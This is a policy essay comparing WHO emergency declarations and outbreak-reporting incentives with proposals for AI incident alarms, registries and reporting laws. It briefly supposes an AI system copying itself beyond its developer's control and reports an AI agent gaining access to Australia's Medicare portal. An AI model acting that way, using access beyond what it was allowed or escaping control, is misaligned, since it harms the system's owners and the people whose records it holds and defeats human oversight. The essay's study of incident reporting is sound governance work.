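The proposals for treating AI as a health problem divide in a similar way. Wagner, Doerr and Schmit focused mainly on harm that software already does, and Wasil on catastrophes that have not happened. "AI safety" can refer to either concern, much as "global health" covers both regimes. A politician can support AI safety without saying which harms to address or whom to protect.

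As with the two health regimes, researchers can count AI's present harms but have to imagine its future ones. In both fields, some capacity can address both present and future harms. A legal duty to report incidents, or a right to inspect a company's models, would help regulators deal with biased software today and more dangerous systems later. But an inspectorate set up only to look for bioweapons risks would have little reason to look for bias, just as a laboratory equipped only for Ebola would miss hepatitis.

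The parallel is weaker on geography. Critics of global health security object that rich countries protect themselves against diseases of the poor. Human extinction would affect every country, and many of the present harms from AI occur in rich countries. So it is harder to dismiss concern about future AI as Western self-interest, though powerful states could still use that concern for their own ends.

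Present and future harms from AI share a source more often than diseases do. Malaria and a new influenza come from different organisms and need different drugs, while one company may sell a biased product this year and build a much more dangerous system later. Rules on testing and liability could apply to both, so governments may face less of a trade-off between present and future harms than a health ministry does when it chooses between bed nets and a vaccine stockpile. Officials' time and public attention would still be limited.

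Pandemic planners can point to the 1918 influenza pandemic and COVID-19, but no AI system has caused a disaster on that scale. People who warn of an AI disaster on that scale therefore depend more on imagined scenarios, and they risk losing credibility, as happened after predictions that AIDS would destroy states.

Humanitarians can argue for treating malaria first because the drugs are cheap and proven. Advocates for today's victims of AI often can't rely on this argument to the same degree, because harms such as deepfakes have no comparably reliable remedy.

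People in both fields also disagree about values. Humanitarians hold that a life counts equally on either side of a border, which raises the question of whether suffering now and suffering in thirty years also count equally. Butcher and colleagues see this as the main moral difference between the humanitarian and threat models, since both aim to save lives but the threat model gives future victims much more weight. Someone who counts future victims equally may still prefer to help people now because the benefit is more certain, while someone who thinks present victims have a stronger claim would prefer it even if the forecasts were reliable.

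## How an international health emergency is declared

Since the revised International Health Regulations took effect in 2007, WHO's Director-General has been able to declare a *public health emergency of international concern* (PHEIC). The Regulations define this as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. A declaration resembles a securitizing move, but the danger does not have to be existential, and the Director-General has to follow a written procedure.

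### Four questions about an outbreak

Every government must keep an office that WHO can reach at any hour. When local health workers report something urgent, national officials have 48 hours to assess it. They use a short questionnaire in Annex 2 of the Regulations, which replaced the old list of three diseases:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
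3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. It must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, or a new subtype of human influenza, without going through the questions first.

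Mexico could answer yes to all four questions about swine flu in 2009. According to Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, the first cases appeared in March, and by mid-April Mexico had linked more than 60 deaths to the virus, so the impact looked serious. The event was unexpected because the strain was new and killed an unusual number of young adults. The virus had already spread to the United States. Restrictions were likely, and several countries soon suspended flights from Mexico or banned imports of pork, which does not transmit the virus.

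The first answer later looked doubtful because the pandemic turned out fairly mild, but the other three were still more than enough to require notification. Annex 2 allows for false alarms, which is reasonable when the only immediate consequence is a message to WHO.

The 24-hour reporting deadline starts when officials assess an outbreak, not when the first person falls ill, so a country with few laboratories can meet it and still report weeks late. Governments were supposed to have adequate surveillance by 2012, and the last extensions ran out in 2016. In *Updating the International Health Regulations*, Patel and George cite a survey in which two-thirds of countries fell short. A separate review of 182 countries found that only about half were operationally ready for COVID-19. Patel and George blame a lack of money more than indifference. They note that countries assess themselves, so even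 these figures may be too favorable.

### When the warning comes from somebody else

Under the old rules, WHO could issue recommendations only after a government reported an outbreak. The 2005 Regulations let it use other sources, such as doctors, journalists and online networks that track disease. WHO assesses the report and then asks the government concerned to verify it. The government has 24 hours to reply. If it refuses WHO's help, WHO can share what it knows with other countries. The 2024 amendments strengthened this provision slightly. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows that they changed "may" to "should", so that WHO "should" now share the information if the risk is great enough.

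WHO gives more protection to information that governments report themselves. It normally keeps a notification from general circulation until the Director-General declares an emergency, international spread is confirmed, or there is evidence that the country cannot cope. This secrecy protects the reporting country's trade, so that its government has less to lose by being honest. It has little to do with military or intelligence concerns.

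### A committee advises and one person decides

A Director-General who thinks an emergency is under way consults the affected country and then convenes an Emergency Committee. The Director-General chooses its members from a roster of experts, and the affected country should have nominated at least one of them. That country can present its case to the committee but cannot ask for a postponement. The committee advises on whether there is an emergency and what to recommend. The Director-General must consider this advice and the scientific evidence, and then decides alone.

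In January 2020, the committee on the new coronavirus split, and Tedros used this discretion to wait until it met again a week later and supported a declaration. In July 2022, he declared an emergency over mpox even though a majority of that committee opposed it.

From 2009 to the end of 2025, Directors-General declared eight emergencies:

| Declared | Event | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | H1N1 influenza (swine flu) | August 2010 |
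| May 2014 | Polio | Still in force at the end of 2025 |
| August 2014 | Ebola in West Africa | March 2016 |
| February 2016 | Birth defects and other disorders linked to Zika | November 2016 |
| July 2019 | Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | June 2020 |
| January 2020 | COVID-19 | May 2023 |
| July 2022 | Mpox | May 2023 |
| August 2024 | Mpox, after a new variant spread in central Africa | September 2025 |

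A declaration allows the Director-General to issue *temporary recommendations*, such as screening travelers as they leave an affected country. Under the Regulations, these are "non-binding advice" and lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. They may not continue past the second annual meeting of WHO's member states after the declaration.

The declaration itself has no expiry date and lasts until the Director-General decides that the event no longer fits the definition. Polio has been an emergency since 2014, and successive Directors-General have renewed the temporary recommendations on it, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that these cannot continue past the second World Health Assembly after the declaration. The COVID-19 emergency ended in a more orderly way. Tedros declared it over in May 2023 and a few months later issued *standing recommendations*, which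 are meant for continuing risks. People were still dying from the disease, but in the terms of securitization theory he had moved it from emergency handling back to routine.

### Going further than WHO advises

Governments may take stricter measures than WHO recommends, but they must justify them under Article 43. The measures must be based on scientific principles and the available evidence, and must not restrict travel more than a reasonable alternative would. A government that turns travelers away or delays them by more than 24 hours must inform WHO of the measure and its reasons within 48 hours, and review the measure within three months. WHO can ask the government to reconsider but cannot impose a penalty.

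The duty did little to restrain governments during COVID-19. Burci, Strobeyko and Morich (2024), in *Global Health Law Reforms*, mention widespread and disproportionate restrictions on travel and trade, and poor compliance with the duty to share information.

The Regulations' definition of a "health measure" excludes "law enforcement or security measures". A government that closes a border on health grounds has to explain itself to WHO, but one that closes it on security grounds could argue that Article 43 does not apply. Calling the problem a security matter would then free the government from one of the few international checks on its actions, even if that check is weak.

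### The pandemic emergency and the states that rejected it

COVID-19 led governments to amend the Regulations. The United States began the process in January 2022 because it preferred improving the existing rules to negotiating a new treaty. More than 100 other countries proposed over 300 amendments. Many developing countries wanted guaranteed access to vaccines and money. In June 2024, governments agreed on a much shorter set of amendments, which took effect on September 19, 2025.

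The main change to the alarm is a higher level called a *pandemic emergency*. The Director-General can declare one only for a communicable disease that already counts as a PHEIC and meets four further conditions. The disease must be spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also require a faster and fairer international response involving all parts of government and society. The separate Pandemic Agreement uses the same definition.

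Patel and George had criticized the emergency declaration for being all or nothing, and the new, higher level only partly addresses their criticism. In January 2020, the committee had to choose between a full emergency and none. A lower level for worrying but uncertain events might have helped it act a week earlier. Governments considered such a level, called an "early action alert", but rejected it. The level they added applies to situations in which few people would still need a warning.

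The amendments also require governments to name an authority to coordinate their work under the Regulations, and they set up a committee of states to oversee implementation. The United States and the European Union wanted a body that would press countries to comply, but the committee, modeled largely on an African proposal, can only advise and assist. Burci and colleagues still consider it a real improvement, since the Regulations had no such committee before. They worry more that the new provisions on fairness could politicize rules that health officials had treated as technical.

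Amendments to the Regulations bind every state that does not reject them in time. Eleven states rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said that their legislatures needed more time to approve the text and that they expected to accept it later. Governments had cut the deadline from 18 months to ten in 2022, as part of the American package. The other four states appear to have had political objections. It is unclear what a Director-General's declaration of a pandemic emergency would mean for countries that have not accepted the term.

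The American letter to WHO gave no reasons, but Rubio and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., publicly objected that vague wording would give WHO influence over American health policy. Kennedy's department also claimed that the new rules would let WHO order lockdowns. The text does not support this claim, since the recommendations are still non-binding and the Director-General cannot enforce them.

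By then the United States was already leaving WHO. President Trump gave notice in January 2025, citing WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, its susceptibility to political pressure from member states and the size of American contributions. The withdrawal took effect a year later. It is unclear whether the 2005 Regulations still bind the United States, because states outside WHO can be parties to them, as the Holy See is.

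### How WHO got its emergency powers

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen argue that WHO took its emergency powers before anyone had granted them. In the mid-1990s, governments began discussing how to extend the Regulations to unknown diseases, but made little progress because nobody could specify in advance which outbreaks would count as emergencies or what WHO should then recommend.

The SARS outbreak led WHO's member states to write its power to declare an emergency into law in 2005. In the spring of 2003, WHO publicly criticized China for suppressing information, although it had traditionally avoided criticizing member states. It also advised travelers to avoid the worst affected parts of China, Hong Kong and Canada, which it had no mandate to do. These governments protested publicly while working hard to get the warnings lifted. WHO then published several accounts that presented SARS as the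 model of a new kind of threat and credited its own response for the success.

These lasting powers create the "emergency trap". Officials who can declare emergencies are tempted to declare more of them, because people will blame them for not declaring one when they could have, and because each emergency extends the organization's reach. Scholars had described a similar pattern within states, where governments seldom give back all the powers they gain in a crisis. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen think international organizations are more vulnerable to it, since no parliament or court supervises them closely.

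In 2009, WHO declared a PHEIC but also used a separate scale of pandemic phases, and its website said that a pandemic would cause "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". In early May, WHO removed this criterion without public discussion. On June 11, it announced a pandemic, although the disease was no more severe than seasonal flu. Twenty-two European governments had signed vaccine contracts that depended on such an announcement, and 11 of the contracts took effect immediately. Those governments had to buy large amounts of vaccine they never used. When WHO finally published the names of its Emergency Committee in 2010, many members turned out to have close ties to drug companies.

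A WHO-appointed review committee held public hearings and found no direct evidence that the industry had influenced WHO's decisions. It also thought the new definition of a pandemic matched what WHO had always meant. But it criticized WHO for its secrecy about the members and its poor handling of their conflicts of interest.

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen propose constitutional checks like those democracies place on emergency powers. They suggest separating the power to declare an emergency from the power to decide the response, so that nobody can give themselves powers by declaring one. They also propose limits on what the Director-General may recommend and a review afterward by a court, a legal office or an assembly of states. In 2010, much of the pressure for review came from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a group of European legislators with no authority over WHO.

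The 2024 amendments adopted some of this. The Director-General now has to publish the membership of the Emergency Committee and the evidence behind the recommendations. The conditions for a pandemic emergency are part of the Regulations, so WHO cannot change them by editing a web page. But the Director-General still both declares the emergency and issues the recommendations.

The record since 2009 only modestly supports the idea of a trap. If emergency powers were self-reinforcing, declarations should have come easily, but about five years passed before the next one. The Emergency Committee on MERS, another deadly coronavirus, met ten times between 2013 and 2015 without recommending a declaration. In 2014, WHO declared the Ebola emergency more than a month after MSF had called the epidemic out of control. Criticism of the 2009 declaration may have made WHO more cautious, in which case public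 scrutiny can counteract the trap. The polio emergency is better evidence for Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, since it has become close to permanent.

### Whether WHO is too strong or too weak

Many scholars argue that states keep control of WHO through its mandate and its money, and that what matters is whether governments carry out their obligations. Meier (2022), in *Implementation of the International Health Regulations*, traces governments' poor implementation of the rules to WHO's first decades, when it already lagged behind emerging diseases.

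COVID-19 is the strongest case for this view. Patel and George write that WHO's declaration of January 30, 2020, is widely regarded as too late. But the independent panel that reviewed the pandemic response in 2021 found that even after the declaration, most countries waited to see what would happen instead of preparing, and it called February 2020 a lost month. Many governments also restricted travel from China, ignoring the advice WHO gave when it declared the emergency.

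The effect of a WHO emergency announcement depends on what governments and companies have agreed beforehand to do in response. Vaccine contracts explain much of why WHO seemed too powerful in 2009 and powerless in 2020. In 2009, governments had already promised companies that they would buy vaccines if WHO made an announcement, so the announcement moved large sums of money within days. In January 2020, governments had tied very little to a PHEIC, so the declaration mostly just informed people.

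In 2009 the power came largely from contracts that governments had signed voluntarily, which weakens the emergency trap. Anyone designing an alarm should therefore look for danger first in what it triggers automatically, rather than in the wording of the declaration or the official's legal authority.

### An alarm for AI

Some AI disasters would already fall under the Regulations, which define a disease as any illness that could cause significant harm, "irrespective of origin or source". If somebody used a chatbot to design a virus and released it, the country where people fell ill would have to notify WHO as usual. But the Regulations do not cover events that make nobody ill, such as an attack on a power grid or an AI system copying itself to computers outside its developer's control.

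Developers of the most advanced AI models set their own triggers in frontier safety policies, which state the dangerous capabilities that would require them to add safeguards. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) criticizes these policies for concentrating on preventing harm without preparing anyone to respond together if prevention fails, and for treating each hazard separately. Mengesha's example is a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety systems, which no policy clearly covers. In such a crisis, companies, cloud providers and regulators would be discussing their plans with one another for the first time.

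Mengesha proposes a *Scenario Response Registry* run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organization would do and what resources it had set aside. The registry would compare the plans, point out gaps and run regular exercises. Organizations with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if their trigger was met and they failed to act.

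The argument for showing everyone's plans in advance draws on climate change experiments in which players must contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. When players do not know exactly where the danger point lies, they stop cooperating, even if they all want to avoid the disaster, because each expects the others to hold back. Seeing the others' plans should make their behavior more predictable.

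Mengesha cites the International Health Regulations as a model because they make states report quickly and so give everyone the same information. The registry has no equivalent of WHO's emergency declaration. Each organization would act when its own threshold was met, and nobody would announce that a scenario had arrived or ended. WHO's declaration reaches everyone, but few have agreed what to do in response. The two would work better together. For example, the cloud provider's plan could begin "if the authority declares an AI emergency", just as the European vaccine contracts depended on WHO.

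Copying the health procedure for AI would leave three questions open, the first being what would count as an event. Regulators adapting Annex 2 would ask whether an AI incident was serious, unexpected, likely to affect other countries and likely to make other governments block the system. Popular AI products are available almost everywhere, and their behavior often surprises the people who built them. A chatbot that began giving rude answers after an update would be both unexpected and international, so if meeting any two criteria were enough, its developer would have to notify the authority. An AI version would therefore need to make seriousness a requirement. It would also help to have several levels of severity, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear incidents. Abraham and colleagues' six phases would not work as severity levels, because they describe trends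 in frequent harms, while an emergency might be a single event.

In health, the government usually learns of an outbreak first, but with AI the company would often be the first to know of a problem. Reports from employees, customers and outside researchers would therefore matter even more than non-state reports do for WHO. No international organization has the standing to declare an AI emergency, so the decision would probably fall to a national official, who has police and courts and could do much more with a declaration than WHO can. This makes Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen's separation of powers more important for AI than for health. One body could declare the emergency, and another could decide whether to restrict a company or shut down a system. The declaring body would also need strict rules on conflicts of interest, since many of the people who understand advanced AI work for the companies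 that build it, or used to.

Ending the emergency may be the hardest part. Officials can usually tell that an epidemic is over because the number of cases falls. But if somebody steals an AI model and puts it online, people can keep copying it indefinitely, and officials could never show that the danger had passed. An AI emergency could then last as long as the one for polio. A fixed limit would be safer. The declaration itself, not just the recommendations, could lapse after three months unless a legislature or court renewed it. Ordinary regulators would then take over any continuing danger, such as the stolen model.

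Regulators would also have to choose carefully which actions an alarm should trigger. Sharing information, calling a meeting and preserving records could be automatic, because they do little harm if the alarm proves false. Shutting down a service that hospitals depend on should need a separate decision, because in 2009 governments committed to expensive vaccine purchases before anyone knew how serious the disease would be, and ended up with unused vaccine.

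## Incentives to conceal outbreaks and AI incidents

A warning depends on someone reporting the first cases, and doing so may harm whoever reports them. A government that notifies WHO of an outbreak gives other countries time to prepare, but those countries may respond by banning its exports and turning back its travelers, and tourists may cancel their trips.

### What reporting cost Peru, India and South Africa

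Peru reported cholera in early 1991. Bolivia, Chile and Ecuador soon banned its perishable food, and the European Community stopped imports of its fish. Cash and Narasimhan note in *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* that nobody had documented a cholera outbreak caused by commercially imported food. They put Peru's trade losses for the year at more than $770 million, over a fifth of its exports.

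That figure is probably far too high. *The Economic Impact of the Cholera Epidemic in Peru* (Suárez and Bradford, 1993), a study commissioned by USAID, used trade data that had come in since the first forecasts. It found export losses of about $8 million, mostly from perishable goods in transit when the bans began. Exports of fish meal, the product that had caused most concern, rose that year. Tourism earnings fell by about $77 million, but Suárez and Bradford attributed only a fifth of this to cholera, because Peru also had a guerrilla war and an overvalued currency. That share is an assumption, and another economist attributed about 80 percent of the fall to the disease.

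A government has to decide whether to report long before such data exist. In March 1991, Peruvian officials and business leaders were forecasting losses of $1 billion. An exaggerated forecast can discourage a health minister from reporting just as much as an accurate one can, and the $770 million figure may have discouraged other governments for years. Some of the damage was hard to count. In *Cholera Compounds Peru's Economic Misery* (Los Angeles Times, 1991), an exporter said that some foreign buyers would take Peruvian goods only if the label did not say Peru.

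In September 1994, doctors in the Indian city of Surat saw patients with what looked like pneumonic plague. Officials could have waited a week for laboratory results but announced an outbreak at once. As many as 500,000 people fled the area. Countries across Asia and the Middle East stopped flights, several banned Indian food, and Italy embargoed all Indian goods, although WHO had asked for no restrictions. India lost at least 2.2 million tourists that season. Cash and Narasimhan report that most estimates of the total loss exceed $2 billion, though the revisions to Peru's loss estimates are a reason for some caution about that figure. India counted 876 suspected cases and 52 deaths, but a later Indian investigation concluded that none of the cases met WHO's bacteriological standard for plague.

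The United States had 14 confirmed cases of plague and two deaths in the same year, and nobody restricted its trade. The penalty India faced therefore depended less on the danger than on the country's poverty and on television pictures of people fleeing in masks.

South Africa's experience in 2021 is the clearest example, because its scientists did what the rules are meant to encourage. They found a new variant of the COVID-19 virus through genetic sequencing, and the government announced it within days, on November 25. Britain suspended flights from six southern African countries the next day, and the United States soon barred most travelers from eight. WHO named the variant Omicron and advised against such bans. Dutch scientists then found it in samples taken before South Africa's announcement, so it had already reached Europe. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that "excellent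 science should be applauded and not punished". The United States lifted its ban at the end of December, when Omicron was already spreading widely there.

A short delay may have given hospitals some time to prepare, so the bans were not necessarily irrational for the countries that imposed them. But the bans applied to countries that had looked for the variant, while countries that did little sequencing kept their flights.

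### The first weeks of SARS and COVID-19

China was slow to report SARS to the World Health Organization (WHO). According to Malani and Laxminarayan's *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (2007), health officials in Guangdong province told the national ministry about a cluster of unusual pneumonia in November 2002. China did not report it to WHO until early February 2003, and did not let WHO's teams into Guangdong until early April. In late February, an infected doctor from the province had spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 other people on his floor, who carried the virus to Canada, Singapore and Vietnam. By May there were about 7,000 cases in 30 countries.

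Concealing the outbreak only postponed the economic damage to China, and the outbreak grew in the meantime. Chinese hotels lost 80 percent of their guests while it lasted, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*.

The COVID-19 delay was shorter but did more harm. On December 31, 2019, the health commission in Wuhan announced 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause, and WHO learned of them from the internet. Chinese authorities did not publicly confirm human-to-human spread until January 20. Talwar, Griffith and colleagues judge in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) that local reporting delays set back the global response by several weeks. A review committee of 20 experts found that early reports from several countries were incomplete, according to WFPHA's *Functioning of the International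 Health Regulations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021). The committee thought the regulations were sound but that governments had failed to follow them.

### A simple model of the decision

Suppose a government has found an outbreak and wants only to minimize its own losses. If it reports the outbreak, it loses R from other countries' restrictions and receives aid worth A, for a net loss of R − A.

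If it conceals the outbreak, there is a probability p that somebody exposes it. It then suffers the same restrictions plus a penalty C, which could include lost trust or a dismissed minister. Whether or not anyone finds out, the outbreak also grows because help comes late, and this costs L. Concealment therefore costs p(R + C) + L on average. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

p ≥ (R − A − L) / (R + C)

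The numbers below are invented and stand for no real country or currency.

| | R | A | C | L | Reporting pays if p is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 0.43 |
| Milder restrictions | 60 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 0.20 |
| Double the aid | 100 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 0.36 |
| Double the penalty | 100 | 10 | 80 | 30 | 0.33 |

In the starting case, a government that thinks it has a one-in-three chance of being caught will stay silent. If trading partners cut their restrictions from 100 to 60, it will report. Raising the penalty by 40 has a smaller effect, because the government faces the penalty only if it is caught but faces the restrictions whenever it reports. If R falls to 40, the threshold is zero and the government is better off reporting even if it would never be caught.

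The model's main weakness is that it treats the government as a single calculating actor. A provincial official who will lose his job over an outbreak has a different R from the country as a whole. The model also covers only one outbreak, while governments expect to deal with each other again. *Reporting Infectious Diseases Truthfully to Reduce Public Psychological Panic* (He, 2023) found that a country is more willing to report truthfully in a repeated game than in a single one.

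### What the published models add

Malani and Laxminarayan's model has three players: the country with the outbreak, its trading partners and WHO. The country first decides how much to spend on surveillance. If it detects an outbreak, it chooses whether to report. After a report, WHO gives medical aid and the trading partners impose sanctions, without coordinating with each other. The country reports if

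S ≤ (e₀ − e₁) × y

where S is the cost of the sanctions, e₀ the chance that the outbreak becomes an epidemic without aid, e₁ the chance with aid, and y the loss of its own residents in an epidemic. The deaths of foreigners do not enter the calculation, which is one reason a country reports too little from the world's point of view.

Malani and Laxminarayan's model includes no penalty for concealment, because WHO has no power to impose one and they doubt that other countries would punish a nation in the middle of an epidemic. They instead consider sanctions against countries that have not reported an outbreak. In 2005, for example, Vietnam banned poultry from 16 countries over bird flu, in some cases before any outbreak there. In Bulgaria, poultry sales fell by 60 percent before anyone had found the virus there.

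Such suspicion seems unfair, but it encourages countries to report, because a country that already bears some of the cost has less to lose by doing so. In the simple model, if trading partners impose restrictions worth 30 on a silent country, the threshold in the starting case falls from 0.43 to 0.27.

Better tests can discourage governments from reporting outbreaks. A more accurate test makes a reported outbreak more believable, so trading partners respond to it more harshly. It also makes the absence of a report more reassuring, so they relax restrictions on countries that report nothing. Reporting then brings a larger penalty relative to staying silent, and a government may report less and spend less on surveillance. Malani and Laxminarayan present this as a possibility, not a prediction. The response to Omicron fits the claim about harsher reactions, since precise sequencing gave other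 governments a definite finding to react to.

Tracking rumors is a partial answer to concealment. Malani and Laxminarayan (2011) argue in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, the published version of the model, that informal surveillance is less likely to discourage disclosure because the information arrives whether or not the government cooperates. In the simple model, informal surveillance raises p.

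They also suggest that WHO could offer to audit countries' surveillance. Countries that knew they were safe would volunteer first, to escape general suspicion. Trading partners would then think worse of the countries that remained, so the safest of those would volunteer next, and so on until only the riskiest had refused. This would work only if everyone trusts the auditor, because a government can easily fake negative tests.

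### Whether governments respond to incentives

The best test of how incentives affect outbreak reporting involves meningitis. After an outbreak among pilgrims in 1987, Saudi Arabia required visitors to Mecca to be vaccinated. The vaccine was too expensive for many African pilgrims, and their governments may have feared that reporting cases would bring the pilgrims more scrutiny at the border. In 1996, WHO and its partners set up a program that provided subsidized vaccine only to countries that reported enough cases.

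*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examined disease reports from 54 African countries. After Saudi Arabia required Hajj pilgrims to be vaccinated against meningitis, another 5 percent or so of the countries stopped reporting the disease each year. Once an international program began supplying vaccines to countries that reported outbreaks, about 6 percent more of them reported meningitis each year. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no similar change.

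The decline was steepest in countries outside the "meningitis belt" south of the Sahara. A country outside the belt with a few cases could plausibly report none. Nobody would have believed a country in the belt that reported no cases, so p in the simple model was higher there.

The evidence that aid encourages countries to report outbreaks is stronger than the evidence that they are deterred from reporting. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles as a control, the decline in reported meningitis was only marginally significant, but the later rise remained clear. WHO also introduced a standard method for reporting meningitis in 1996, which probably accounts for part of the rise. The researchers caution that a study of this kind cannot prove causation.

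Some governments fail to report outbreaks because they have not detected them. Talwar and colleagues surveyed 56 field epidemiologists who worked in 19 countries and territories, mostly in the Asia-Pacific region. Half said that a lack of staff had a high impact on reporting, a larger share than for any other barrier. Among factors that help reporting, training and adequate resources were each rated as having a high impact by about 71 percent. In follow-up interviews, participants also raised economic and reputational worries. The sample was small and self-selected, and it consisted mainly of outbreak investigators, who may never learn why a minister held back a report. Still, reducing the trade losses that follow a report would do little to improve reporting from a district with no one to investigate cases.

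### Trade fears and official secrets

Villarreal (2022), in *The Multilevel Dimension of Rules-Based Disease Surveillance beyond the State*, lists three political reasons a government may withhold information: it may fear looking incompetent, have no habit of publishing what it does, or expect other states to overreact. Only the last is about trade, and none requires treating disease as a matter of national security.

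A government that conceals an outbreak to protect its exports should become more open when the expected losses shrink or aid increases. If the information is classified, however, an official has reason to stay silent even when disclosure would benefit the country, because the law punishes him personally for revealing it. Classification can also keep information from the country's own doctors, which does not protect its trade once the disease is spreading.

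Peru, India and South Africa all reported, so their cases are evidence that reporting is costly, but not that the cost leads to secrecy. Cash and Narasimhan expected other countries to learn from India's losses and keep quiet, which is plausible but hard to check. The meningitis study comes closer to showing concealment. That case involved access to Mecca and to vaccine, and there was no sign of classification. These cases therefore support the view that pressure leads to secrecy whatever the framing.

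Economic motives and state secrecy both contributed to the concealment of SARS in China. Guangdong's leaders had economic reasons to avoid alarm before the Lunar New Year, when people travel and spend. Chinese rules from 1996 also made an infectious outbreak a state secret until the health ministry announced it, and an early report on the Guangdong cases was marked top secret. In April 2003, a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that one army hospital in Beijing had about 60 SARS patients, when the ministry had admitted to only 12 in the whole city. Fear of lost trade does not explain why the army's cases were missing from the ministry's count. The 1996 rules grew out of China's general system of state secrecy, so they are not evidence that WHO's health-security language made China secretive.

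In Wuhan, the evidence points mainly to political control as the motive for concealment. Police punished eight people for spreading "rumors" about the illness, and in early January 2020 the national health commission told laboratories not to publish findings without permission. Officials who feared their superiors had reason to suppress information regardless of trade, though trade may also have influenced them.

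The clearest case of classification comes from the United States, where officials told Reuters in March 2020 that the White House had ordered the health department to hold its main coronavirus meetings in secret, which shut out experts without security clearances. Fear of trade sanctions is an unlikely motive, since the virus had come from abroad. The secrecy probably came from treating the disease as a national security matter. The White House insisted that it had been transparent.

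### The agent in the Medicare portal

Malani and Laxminarayan compare a company that finds a defect in its product to a country with an outbreak. A government can help or punish the company, while its scattered customers and investors can only take their business elsewhere. Nobody can promise the company that its customers will be lenient if it discloses the defect.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out computer tasks with little supervision) gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI discovered the access in August and told the Australian government in September.

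From June to August, OpenAI did not know about the incident, so no incentive to report could have helped. This part of the delay resembles an outbreak in a district without a laboratory, and the remedy is better monitoring. From August to September, OpenAI knew and the Australian government did not. The reporting model describes this second part of the delay, but the delay does not prove concealment, because a company needs time to establish what its agent did, and OpenAI did disclose the incident.

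For an AI developer, R includes lost customers, lawsuits and the risk that regulators delay its next product. A may be close to zero, because WHO sends experts to help a country contain Ebola, but no agency does the same for a company trying to contain its agent. The largest difference is in L. A government that hides an outbreak sees its own citizens fall ill, while the harm from an agent in a foreign portal falls mostly on the foreign government and the people whose records it holds. In the invented example, the threshold rises from 0.43 to 0.64 if L is zero, and to 0.71 if the company also receives no aid.

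A company may therefore have less reason to report than a government, unless exposure is likely. The portal's owner might notice the intrusion but have trouble tracing it to a particular developer. Employees might speak out, so legal protection for whistleblowers makes exposure more likely.

Monitoring creates the same difficulty for AI developers as sequencing did for South Africa. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than a careless rival, and will look more dangerous if it publishes them. Customers could reduce this disadvantage by distrusting companies that never report incidents. Independent audits might also start the process that Malani and Laxminarayan described, with the safest companies volunteering first.

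### Reporting duties for AI developers

Lawmakers have begun to require reports. The main duties that apply to developers of advanced AI in California, New York and the European Union are these:

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
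| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems such as those used in hiring | 15 days at most; 10 after a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

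The Medicare case shows how much these duties can miss. California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so the months before August would not count. The law's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It includes loss of control only if it causes death or injury, though a separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that entered a government portal and injured nobody would probably not meet the definition. Even if it did, the report would go to California's emergency services office, and the law does not require the developer to tell Australia. The New York and EU laws also direct reports to their own authorities.

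State penalties are another weak point. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, and New York up to $3 million for a repeated one. Fines of that size hardly change the incentive to conceal incidents for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, which is large enough to matter.

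Heavier fines may discourage companies from volunteering information that no law requires. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They distinguish reporting meant for learning, which helps others avoid the same mistake, from reporting meant for accountability, which holds someone responsible. One system seldom does both well, because people will not volunteer their errors to an agency that may fine them.

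Wei and Heim suggest separate reporting systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of workers, such as pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. An AI equivalent could collect confidential reports of near misses, and a separate regulator could receive mandatory reports of serious harm and complaints from the public.

They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people, because each sees only part of what happens. One study they cite estimated that the American aviation system captured 91 percent of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one channel, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent. For AI, cloud providers, business customers and the owners of systems that agents enter could also report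 incidents. Their reports would raise the chance of exposure without a larger fine.

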